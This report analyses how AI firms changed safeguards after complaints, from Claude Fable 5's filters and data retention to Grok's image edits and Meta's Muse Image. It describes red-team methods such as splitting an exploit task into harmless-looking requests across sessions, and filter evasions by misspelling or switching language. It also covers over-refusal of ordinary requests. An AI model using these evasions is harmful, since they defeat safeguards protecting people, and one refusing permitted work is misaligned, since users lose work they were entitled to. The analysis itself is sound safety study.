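Verification can resolve some of the most justified complaints with little loss of safety, provided that the checks work and nobody steals an approved user's login. It may also reduce the pressure to improve the public filter. A virologist at a large institute who gains access has less reason to keep complaining, so a virologist at a small laboratory who can't get access loses an influential ally.

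### What the 85% and 60% figures count

Anthropic introduced the August biology update as a large reduction in false positives, but its 85% figure counts all biology-related fallbacks, including the correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks a day, of which 100 were for research questions that Anthropic wanted to block and 900 were false positives. An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks. If the new filter still catches all 100 research questions, 50 of those 150 are false positives, a drop of 94%. If it misses 40 of the research questions, 90 of the 150 are false positives, a drop of 90%.

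Axios used the word "interventions" for both numbers. Its 85% is presumably the August improvement again, because Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The 60% is a rate per session and applies only to some users. Axios didn't give the starting point for the 60%, which matters because the cyber filter was stricter in July than in June. Part of the 60% also comes from the new permission to search source code, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone.

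Figures for missed harmful requests are scarcer. The biology announcement includes none. For cybersecurity, the nearest equivalent is a test of known harmful requests, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught practically all of them. But Anthropic set the test and presumably applied its new rules, which no longer count a search of source code as harmful.

Staged attacks provide better evidence. Anthropic's automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model to complete a task such as installing ransomware. It can see when the filter blocks it and can go back and try another approach. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as hard to defeat as Fable 5. If the filter blocks many fewer harmless requests and resists attack equally well, most of the September change was an improvement in its accuracy.

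Gray Swan, an outside security company, also had little success when it used its own automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both good and bad uses. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. With no successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate on similar harmful questions could plausibly still be as high as about 3%.

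### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many requests and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries. It warns that these models could spread nearly the same abilities without the safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as part of such an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers it, so the developer gets a weaker model's answers to train on.

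Anthropic hasn't announced that it has relaxed this filter. The company also now watermarks Claude's text, which might help it recognise a model trained on Claude's answers, so its protection against copying has probably become stronger.

The people this filter is designed to stop can hardly complain in public, and Anthropic benefits from it because every successful copy is a potential competitor. Without these advantages, the filter might be vulnerable if backlash mainly destroys protections whose beneficiaries don't know about them, because the harm it prevents is remote and would fall on strangers. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how a company treats protections that only cost it money.

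### Thirty days of stored data

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the retention rule affected organisations with zero data retention. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose chats Anthropic already stored for safety purposes. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the organisations' data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

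Anthropic wanted the data because a classifier that looks at one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many exchanges. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, demonstrated part of the problem. In about 74 hours of work, its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

In ten sessions, however, the testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model assembled the pieces or supplied the part that aimed the attack. In one of the four, the testers had Fable 5.1 write some components in separate conversations. A company that deletes each conversation immediately cannot connect them. Stored data can also expose someone using a stolen company login, because activity on the account becomes unusual.

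According to Anthropic, businesses generally understood the reason for the rule, but many in regulated industries found it hard to accept. A firm that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Strict rules also govern who may read privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports, so having a reviewer at Anthropic read them was a problem for such firms even if the data was secure.

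OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, its no-retention rival, on August 19. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers store the required data in their own cloud, according to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026).

CX Today presented Anthropic's eventual change as following OpenAI's. But Anthropic had developed its system with many customers, so competition may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the system's design.

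Anthropic announced the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of the data for signs of stolen logins or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any warnings to the customer's staff. As Popular AI had pointed out about the plan, a copy of the data still exists, so this isn't zero retention in the strictest sense.

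The arrangement probably works best against outsiders. A bank has good reason to act on a warning that its login was stolen, and its staff know what normal use looks like. It may work less well if the person who receives the warning is involved in the misuse. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement whether the system can link activity spread across several customers who each store their own data.

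A clearer loss of protection came before the new system was ready. From September 1, eligible firms could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. The classifiers still checked each exchange, but Anthropic had given up the stored data it said it needed to detect misuse across sessions. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, it kept 30-day retention as the default and still let eligible firms use zero retention until the new system arrived.

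The release arrived two weeks later. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. In *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Kovacs (2026) described the release as a public beta, a trial version open to customers.

The gap had lasted about 12 weeks, and it continues for any firm that still has zero retention and hasn't adopted the new system. A company that loosens a measure only until a better one is ready should eventually end the exemption. If Anthropic never does, it will have withdrawn the measure for those firms.

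### Which changes complaints can explain

Anthropic had planned since the launch to reduce false positives, so the cyber filter, like the biology one, might have improved without complaints. But complaints probably gave the company more reason to act quickly. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the September release as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

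Backlash better explains the changes to the hidden limits and the retention rule. Anthropic changed both after people objected, although it hadn't presented either as temporary and had said the retention rule would also cover future models of similar or greater ability.

The AI researchers who objected got a notice when the safeguard affected them, but the limits stayed. The large regulated firms that objected got an exemption from the rule before its replacement existed. Those firms were relatively few, had a lot to spend and could soon expect a similar service from OpenAI without the rule. Their success fits Wilson's point about small groups with a lot at stake. People with everyday biology questions waited two months for a fix that Anthropic had promised from the start.

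## Filters on chatbots and image generators loosened after complaints

When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's cyber filter, it also published tests of how well the new version resisted attack, which is more than most companies have published after relaxing a filter.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

A test of over-refusal needs harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of them, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 similar requests that really are harmful, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. For the much larger OR-Bench (2024), Cui and colleagues used a language model to turn harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sound suspicious. Models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too, so much of the difference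 between models was in how readily they refused.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of error for the image generator the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025. Filters check each prompt and each finished image. OpenAI tested the system first with only those filters, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests.

| Test prompts | Prohibited images, filters only | With chat refusals | Permitted requests refused, filters only | With chat refusals |
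|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human attackers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by a model | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human attackers' prompts, the extra layer cut prohibited images by about a third but more than doubled refusals of permitted requests. On prompts based on real use, it hardly changed either figure. Over-refusal tests consist mostly of borderline requests, so a 14% rate doesn't mean ordinary users get refused that often.

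### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that anyone could download, rather than users' requests. It removed images that an automated check classed as adult. Fortune (2022) reported that the founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that letting people generate both children and pornography was likely to lead to disaster, so the company had to prevent one or the other.

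Users accused the company of censorship after the release in late November 2022. Creative Bloq quoted one who said "every other classical painting" triggered the filter. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, the filter had also removed so many ordinary pictures of people that the model drew people badly, clothed or not.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 came out about two weeks later. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters." The filter still removed adult content but was less aggressive, and the new model drew better hands and bodies.

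The complaints about false positives were therefore justified. But a more lenient setting on the same filter normally also lets in some more adult images, so the change was probably at least partly a loosening. Nobody seems to have measured how much more easily version 2.1 could produce the combination Mostaque feared. The original filter wouldn't have stopped a determined user, because people could train the model further on adult images, as Mostaque pointed out, according to The Decoder.

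### Bing Chat's turn limits

Microsoft first limited Bing Chat in response to a different set of complaints. In February 2023, about a week after the chatbot's launch, users and journalists were publishing conversations in which it seemed angry or frightened. Prakash (2023) describes one in which it told a Washington Post reporter that it felt "betrayed and angry". This happened mostly in long conversations, so on February 17 Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), the company said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns.

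Other users wanted their long chats back. Microsoft raised the limit from five turns to six the following Tuesday, four days after imposing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Further increases brought the limit to 30 turns on June 1, 15 weeks after it was imposed, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

Microsoft was also working on the cause. When it raised the limit to eight turns, it began tagging text so that the model could better distinguish the user's words, search results and its own earlier replies. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* took the higher limit as a sign that the tagging worked, but Microsoft might have raised it just to please users. Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* quoted Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, who wrote in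 March that the system "seems to be holding up fine". A count of disturbing replies per thousand long conversations would have been better evidence. Still, gradually relaxing a crude limit while fixing the underlying fault is roughly what sharpening should look like from outside.

### Llama 2 and Claude 2.1

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download, with default system instructions to be safe and avoid harmful content. Users soon found it refusing harmless questions, and within three weeks Meta recommended dropping the default instructions so that it would wrongly refuse fewer requests.

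Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 with and without the paragraph of instructions that Meta deleted. The model fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless requests with the instructions and 14% without them, when it still refused nearly all the harmful ones. Deleting the paragraph therefore seems to have made the model better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones. However, XSTest's harmful requests are fairly blatant, and the model could still have become more willing to answer subtler ones.

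Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in November 2023, had a similar reputation for refusing too much. When Claude 3 replaced it the following March, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and advertised the new ones as much less likely to do so. Claude 3 was also more capable, though, and may have understood borderline questions better for that reason alone. It's hard to say how much complaints contributed to the change.

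### OpenAI's wider rules for images

OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL·E image generators from depicting any public figure. The generator it launched in ChatGPT on March 25, 2025, allowed images of adult public figures unless they opted out. It still blocked requests to imitate living artists or edit realistic photographs of children.

OpenAI's Joanne Jang explained the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. Staff didn't want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection, so they let people decide for themselves. She also said that earlier models had refused requests such as making someone in a picture heavier, and that these refusals implied being heavy was offensive.

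Jang argued that companies rarely count what people lose when a model is too cautious, such as jokes that never get made and ideas that never get developed. The reverse argument is that nobody notices the harm a filter prevents. But people do notice when a model refuses them, so Jang's point applies best to things they never try because they expect a refusal.

She didn't mention a particular protest, and the ban on public figures had lasted through several models, so this was more a change of policy than a concession to backlash. Competition may have contributed, and The Decoder noted that rivals such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had fewer restrictions on images. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini, until then among the strictest systems in the magazine's tests, also began making realistic images of Joe Biden and Taylor Swift that October.

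The new rule shifted the burden from people who want pictures to the people shown in them, who have to learn that they can opt out and then fill in a form. Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT to show 15 public figures at the scene of a protest, and it did so for about half. Under the older rules, ChatGPT failed about 3% of the Centre for Countering Digital Hate's tests with political images, Dawn reported. The two groups tested different requests, so the gap between their results can't measure the change and may exaggerate it.

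OpenAI's later tests can't show whether the new rule did harm, because they count only images that break the current rules. If a company stops prohibiting a kind of image, the tests no longer count it, however many its system makes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, produced a prohibited image that got past the filters for 27 of 3,112 prompts designed to elicit one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a later test in which version 2.5 showed prohibited images in 1.09% of cases and version 2.0 in 1.64%, a difference that could be chance.

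### A less preachy ChatGPT

GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's default model from December 2025, annoyed people by lecturing them. Writers had similar trouble with ChatGPT, and one complained in *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that it had refused to write a romance scene about holding hands. On March 3, 2026, after about 12 weeks, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI said in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that it was responding to feedback that the old model could be overly cautious or preachy, and promised far fewer unnecessary refusals and less moralising before answers.

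OpenAI illustrated the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 with a request for help calculating an arrow's path over a long distance. GPT-5.2 offered to explain the physics but declined to help anyone hit a real target. GPT-5.3 offered to calculate the launch angle, and its reply included questions about the bow and the wind. OpenAI described the difference as the removal of a long preamble, but GPT-5.3 also lacked the earlier model's restriction. That hardly matters in this case, because people can already hit distant targets with arrows without a chatbot's help.

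The safety results are more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 on prohibited sexual content and on self-harm. Two months later, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.5 Instant, which it advertised as more concise and more natural in tone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares all three models on the same difficult prompts. These are the shares of answers that broke OpenAI's rules:

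| Type of content | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 6.0% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| Sexual, involving minors | 9.2% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Self-harm | 6.4% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Gore | 23.4% | 13.3% | 29.7% |
| Nonviolent crime | 5.3% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

Failures on sexual content more than tripled over two updates. Those involving minors doubled, although OpenAI found that the change in the last update could be due to chance. It tested each new model for statistically significant differences only against the model just before it, which can miss a gradual decline.

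Some of the other changes are probably noise. In March, OpenAI's tests showed GPT-5.3 doing much better than GPT-5.2 on nonviolent crime and worse on gore, but the table shows the opposite for both. Results on sexual content and self-harm got worse from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 in both sets of tests, so those changes are more trustworthy.

Users may not have seen much of this decline. OpenAI chose the prompts because they were difficult for its models, and it ran the tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, which include a system meant to stop graphic erotic content and further limits for people OpenAI believes are under 18. When it tried GPT-5.3 on live traffic, it found no increase in bad answers about self-harm.

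Complaints about preachiness may not be the cause either. OpenAI was still planning its adult mode when it released GPT-5.3, and those plans could have affected how it trained the model on sexual content. The friendlier tone didn't undo the protections against emotional dependence that OpenAI had added in an October 2025 update. According to OpenAI, that update raised GPT-5's score for avoiding emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976. On a newer test with simulated users, GPT-5.2 scored 0.952 and GPT-5.3 scored 0.992.

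Results on medical tests were also mixed. GPT-5.3 was better than GPT-5.2 at expressing uncertainty when nobody could know the answer, so cutting caveats hadn't removed the useful ones. But the model was worse with possible emergencies, particularly at judging when to ask for more information before sending someone for care.

Neither system card reports how often the models refused harmless requests. OpenAI advertised fewer refusals as the main benefit of GPT-5.3 but published figures only for the downside. For Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic published a figure only for the benefit.

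### Claude's reminders and Google AI Studio

In the summer of 2025, Claude users noticed that its manner could change abruptly in long conversations. Anthropic was adding instructions to their messages, including ones to avoid flattery and watch for signs that the user was losing touch with reality. The aim was sensible, since long conversations with GPT-4o had harmed some people, but Anthropic also added the instructions when people were editing a novel or debugging code.

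Fitzgerald complained in *The Long Conversation Problem* that the safeguards turned Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic, and that seeing them made users feel watched. Fitzgerald wanted Anthropic to keep them out of sight, whereas critics of Fable 5's hidden limits wanted those limits made visible. A company can satisfy both demands by telling everyone that a safeguard exists without interrupting each conversation to announce it.

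The reminders seem to have outlasted the complaints. Codependent AI, a blog by people with AI companions, reported that users were receiving them again in 2026, after many had moved to Claude from GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, partly because the post is written in the voice of a chatbot describing its own instructions. There are no public figures on whether the reminders have helped anyone.

Google also appears to have kept a stricter filter despite complaints, judging by its developer forum. Around March 11, 2026, users of AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's Gemini models, found that a filter had begun deleting whole answers instead of stopping them partway and leaving the text already written. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, people reported losing fiction, translations and a scene of a baby eating ice cream. Blocked answers also counted towards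 their usage limits. Users wrote that Google had asked for examples and then stopped replying.

The same thread suggests that the filter worked poorly. An Iranian user found that a request blocked in Persian went through in English, and others said a blocked request often succeeded on the second or third try. A filter this inconsistent inconveniences everyone but stops only people who give up easily. By the summer, one user thought the filter had become milder, while others still found it erratic. The forum listed 322 replies by November 20, more than eight months after the change, and Google hadn't announced a fix there.

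Techzine reported that an earlier Gemini change had made an app for abuse survivors unusable because the model rejected their accounts of abuse as too explicit. The developer asked Google to restore the settings that had let users consent to such material.

### How many of these changes were sharpening

| Measure | Time before first easing | Evidence about harmful material | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
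| Stable Diffusion 2.0's training filter | About 2 weeks | A more lenient setting, with no known test of the effect | At least partly loosened |
| Bing Chat's turn limit | 4 days | Technical fix, but no published rate of bad replies | Probably sharpened |
| Llama 2's default instructions | Under 3 weeks | Still refused nearly all blatant requests | Probably sharpened |
| Claude 2.1's refusals | About 15 weeks | Hard to separate from a more capable model | Unclear |
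| DALL·E's ban on public figures | Several models | Formerly banned pictures now allowed | Loosened |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's refusals | About 12 weeks | More prohibited sexual and self-harm answers in tests | Partly loosened |
| Claude's long-conversation reminders | No announced easing | None | Apparently kept |
| AI Studio's deletion of answers | No announced easing in 8 months | Inconsistent blocking | Kept |

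Only Llama 2 has independent figures for both kinds of error, so better data could easily change the other judgements. The speed of the response doesn't separate the two groups either. Meta and Microsoft acted within weeks and seem to have lost little protection, while OpenAI had three months to work on GPT-5.3 and still released a model that did worse on some safety tests.

What a filter blocks may matter more. OpenAI loosened its image rules about public figures, and its models became more permissive about sex, but all three Instant models tested in March scored perfectly on biology. OpenAI then added new biological and cyber safeguards to GPT-5.5 Instant because of that model's abilities. This fits poorly with the prediction that complaints should mostly weaken protections against rare harms to strangers, since the potential victims of a biological weapon are unknown, while a politician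 in a fake photograph is identifiable and can complain loudly. The biology safeguards may have stayed strict because few ChatGPT users ask for what they block, and keeping them strict therefore annoys few people.

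## Backlash that demanded more protection

A politician shown in a fake photograph can object to it, despite usually not being a customer of the company whose model made it. Some customers also ask for more protection, as ChatGPT users did before OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering update in April 2025. At least five other AI products became more protective after people complained.

People who aren't customers have to rely on publicity, unions, courts or governments to pressure a company. Their objections aren't strictly backlash, but they can change a product just as quickly.

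### Risks to a product's own users

On May 20, 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so people can search for anything they have seen. The company planned to release a preview on June 18 and stressed that the pictures would stay on the user's computer.

Security researchers who tried early versions of Recall found that it also saved the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database. Willison (2024) warned on June 1 that malware could now find a huge amount of valuable information in a single file. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported that the data was trivially easy to steal.

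On June 7, 18 days after announcing Recall, Microsoft promised three changes in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would stay off unless users turned it on. Users would have to prove they were present through Windows' sign-in system before viewing anything Recall had saved. Microsoft would also encrypt the database and decrypt pictures only after that check.

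Six days later, Microsoft postponed the wider release and said volunteer testers would get Recall first. It released the feature on April 25, 2025, according to Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), 340 days after first announcing it and about ten months later than planned. By then, people could also remove Recall completely, an option CRN's *Microsoft AI PC Recall Feature Gets Security Update* had reported when Microsoft presented the redesign.

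Alexander Hagenah, a researcher who had exposed Recall's original database, examined the rebuilt version in 2026 and called its new encryption sound. But he found that once the owner had signed in, other software running on the same account could still extract the data. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Microsoft closed his case on April 3, saying it had designed Recall to work this way.

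A second protection, a filter meant to stop Recall from saving sensitive data such as credit card numbers, has done worse. It worked on only two shopping sites in the tests reported in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. The same tester, Avram Piltch, tested it again for The Register, which published the results on August 1, 2025, according to BornCity's *Microsoft Recall still collect credit card data and passwords (July 2025)* (2025). The filter now usually worked when certain keywords were on the screen, but it still missed some sensitive data, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*.

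Leaving Recall off by default probably protected more people than either the encryption or the filter, because it meant their computers saved no screenshots that could be stolen. GeekWire (2026) estimated that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall. The University of Pennsylvania still considered the risk serious enough in April 2025 to urge its administrators to disable the feature.

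The default doesn't help people who appear on somebody else's screen. If someone turns on Recall, it can save messages that their friends had set to disappear. The messaging app Signal dealt with this itself in May 2025 by marking its Windows app as copyright-protected content, which Recall doesn't record.

Microsoft is still looking for a version of Recall that people will accept. By October 2026, it was testing a similar tool that doesn't monitor the screen in the same way, according to Simões (2026) in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada*. TechRadar, in *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*, calls the tool Context Vault and doubts that it will win over sceptics.

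Asking permission was the remedy for Recall, but it failed to protect some ChatGPT users. ChatGPT lets people share a conversation through a link, and in summer 2025 they could tick a box that also let search engines list the linked page. On July 30, Fast Company reported that Google was showing nearly 4,500 of these conversations, some about very personal problems.

OpenAI removed the option the next day. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of information security, called it a short-lived experiment that had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Everyone affected had ticked the box, but many presumably thought they were sharing the chat only with a friend.

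Removing the option was a substantial fix because it stopped people from exposing new chats this way, but it did less for people whose chats were already exposed. OpenAI worked with search engines to remove the old results, but 404 Media reported the following week that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared chats. The people who wrote those chats had good reason not to protest publicly, since protesting could have led more strangers to read them.

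### Copyrighted characters and a dead civil rights leader

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put other people at risk. The company launched it on September 30, 2025, along with an app for sharing its videos. Users needed living people's consent to put them in videos, but they could copy famous characters unless the companies that owned the characters opted out. Cartoon and video game characters soon filled the app.

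On October 3, three days after the app's launch, Sam Altman promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule for living people. Film studios and other large rights holders employ lawyers to look for copying, and the app had put a lot of it in one place.

About a week after the launch, 404 Media reported users' complaints that the new filter blocked too much. OpenAI didn't go back to its original policy. 404 Media later found that misspelled names and indirect descriptions could still produce recognisable characters. The filter therefore burdened ordinary users without stopping everyone who wanted to copy characters, though even an imperfect filter can reduce copying a lot.

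The consent rule also didn't cover dead public figures. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some of them crude or racist, and his daughter Bernice King asked people to stop sending them to her. Sixteen days after the launch, on October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI said representatives of other dead people could also ask it to block their likenesses.

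That arrangement gives the most protection to people with an active estate. A murder victim whose parents have never heard of Sora has no protection until a relative finds a video and works out whom to contact. OpenAI's opt-out for images of living public figures has the same weakness.

### Grok's sexualised edits

In late December 2025, users of the social network X got a new way to alter photos with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many used it to undress women and children in pictures, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, January 3, 2026). Grok posted the results publicly, where the people shown and everyone they knew could see them. At the peak, people used Grok to undress people in photos thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026), and a deputy prime minister was among the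 victims.

On January 9, X introduced its first restriction, which let only paying users create and edit images with Grok on the network. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) pointed out that the separate Grok app still let people generate images for free. Requiring payment may have deterred some abusers by linking their accounts to a card, and it probably reduced the number of images. But the restriction did not forbid subscribers from using Grok on X to undress strangers, so it gave almost no protection to the people they targeted.

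Indonesia then suspended access to Grok on January 10, and Malaysia's regulator ordered temporary restrictions the next day, citing X's repeated failures to reduce the risks, according to ForkLog. On January 14, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in photos (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Musk said the same day that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok.

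The order of events suggests that governments influenced X more than the earlier complaints did, but X may already have been working on the stronger limits. X restricted certain images only in places where they were illegal, and did not name those places. Luka had similarly agreed to keep Replika free of sexual chat in Italy.

Officials mostly welcomed the changes. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks, and Ofcom, the British regulator, called the announcement "a welcome development", according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. The European Commission was less satisfied and announced an investigation on January 26.

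Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, could still use Grok to make sexualised images of people after the new limits. The group also found that an overwhelming majority of a mid-January sample of what users had generated with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. This result is harder to interpret because xAI deliberately offers a "spicy mode" for adult content, and many of the images may have shown invented people.

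In the other, more conclusive test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after the January changes. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that in some cases Grok edited a photo even after the reporters said the person in it was a victim of abuse. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images in such large numbers, but the chatbot still made them when asked.

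The reporters hadn't run the same prompts before the restrictions, so they couldn't measure how much the chatbot had improved. But the limits clearly worked better where the public could see the results. A picture on a busy social network can humiliate someone within minutes. One made in a private chat can also do great harm if its maker sends it to the victim's classmates or employer, and the victim may never learn which tool produced it.

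### Meta's three-day experiment

Meta launched its image generator, Muse Image, on July 7, 2026. One feature let people type the name of any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a new picture. Meta had switched it on for every such account, so people who didn't want to appear had to find the setting and turn it off.

A reporter from the technology site CNET used the feature to make an image of a colleague as a pirate in under a minute, according to Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). The colleague didn't know until the reporter told her. Android Authority reported that Meta had planned to notify people when somebody used their profile. But Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that people weren't notified, which fits CNET's experience.

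Instagram users filled social media with warnings about Meta's new AI tool and instructions for opting out (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the tool an "egregious invasion" of privacy. CAA, an agency that represents actors and other artists, demanded clear consent. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out.

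Meta withdrew the feature on the afternoon of July 10, just over three days after the launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) acknowledges that it had "missed the mark". The union praised the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

Meta removed the feature altogether, although an opt-in rule would have met CAA's main demand. The image generator stayed, and it accepts uploaded photos, so anyone could presumably still save a picture from a public account and use it there, which takes perhaps a minute longer. Meta says it blocks sexual, violent and defamatory images of real people, but no independent tests of these protections seem to exist.

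### Who saw the harm and who spoke up

Paying customers don't seem to have led any of these protests, and neither did the parents' groups that had campaigned over companion apps.

| Case | Time to the main change | Main objectors | Could the people at risk see the harm? | Evidence on the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18 days after the announcement | Security researchers | Not without technical tests | Sound encryption, unreliable filter |
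| ChatGPT's searchable chats | 1 day after a news report | Journalists and users | Only by searching for their own chats | Option removed, but copies survive |
| Sora 2: copyrighted characters | 3 days after launch | Rights holders | Yes | Indirect prompts still worked |
| Sora 2: Martin Luther King Jr. | 16 days after launch | King's family and estate | His family could | No known test |
| Grok's edits of real people | 2 to 3 weeks after launch | People depicted, campaigners and governments | Yes on X, often not in private chats | Public images fell, but the chatbot kept making them |
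| Meta's Instagram feature | 3 days after launch | Instagram users, artists' representatives and privacy advocates | They could see the setting, but not each image | Feature removed, photo uploads still allowed |

One explanation for these cases is that protection increases when the people at risk can see the harm and have someone to represent them. Sora 2 fits this explanation well, because copyright owners and King's family could see what users were making, and both had someone who could negotiate with OpenAI.

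Recall doesn't fit this pattern well, because its future users couldn't have found the flaw themselves and Microsoft acted before any of them had lost data. Researchers found the flaw and made most of the complaints. Journalists played a similar part when ChatGPT chats became searchable, speaking up for people who had reason to keep quiet. A visible harm and a credible objector may therefore be enough to win more protection, even if the objector isn't the person harmed.

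Organised pressure also seems to matter more than individual complaints. Women whom Grok had undressed in images complained publicly, but the stronger limits came only after two countries had restricted access. Meta backed down in three days when a union and a major talent agency joined the protest. But the companies and the fixes also differed. Meta only had to switch off an extra feature, while X was trying to keep its image editor and block some uses of it.

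Well-known protests are a biased test of this explanation because they leave out harms that nobody noticed. Grok is a better test because the same company dealt with visible and hidden versions of the same abuse. After the protests, the number of public images fell sharply, but the private chatbot still generated images undressing people even when told they had not consented. This fits the explanation that the pressure came from what people could see, though public posts may also have been easier to block.

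When people object to a new feature that endangers someone, the quickest response is to switch the feature off. This increases protection, whereas other quick fixes tend to weaken a filter. Meta and OpenAI could do this within days because they didn't need to train a classifier to distinguish good uses from bad ones.

Most of the protections inconvenienced customers little. People who wanted Recall had to turn it on and sign in, and few ChatGPT users probably wanted their conversations to appear on Google. A company that only wanted to avoid annoying its customers might have made those changes anyway. Sora 2 is the best evidence against a simple bias towards customer convenience, because users enjoyed making videos of famous characters and complained when OpenAI restricted them. But the rights holders could sue, which the potential victims of most misuse can't do before the misuse happens.

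## Cheap measures, and strict ones that stayed despite complaints

Most of the protections that companies added after those protests placed little burden on their customers. Some warnings in chatbots' answers have since almost disappeared, while OpenAI has made its age checks stricter, even though they require some adults to prove their age. This is the opposite of what we would expect if backlash removed strict measures and spared less burdensome ones.

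### Medical disclaimers

A medical disclaimer takes a second or two to read. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted the answers that included an explicit statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

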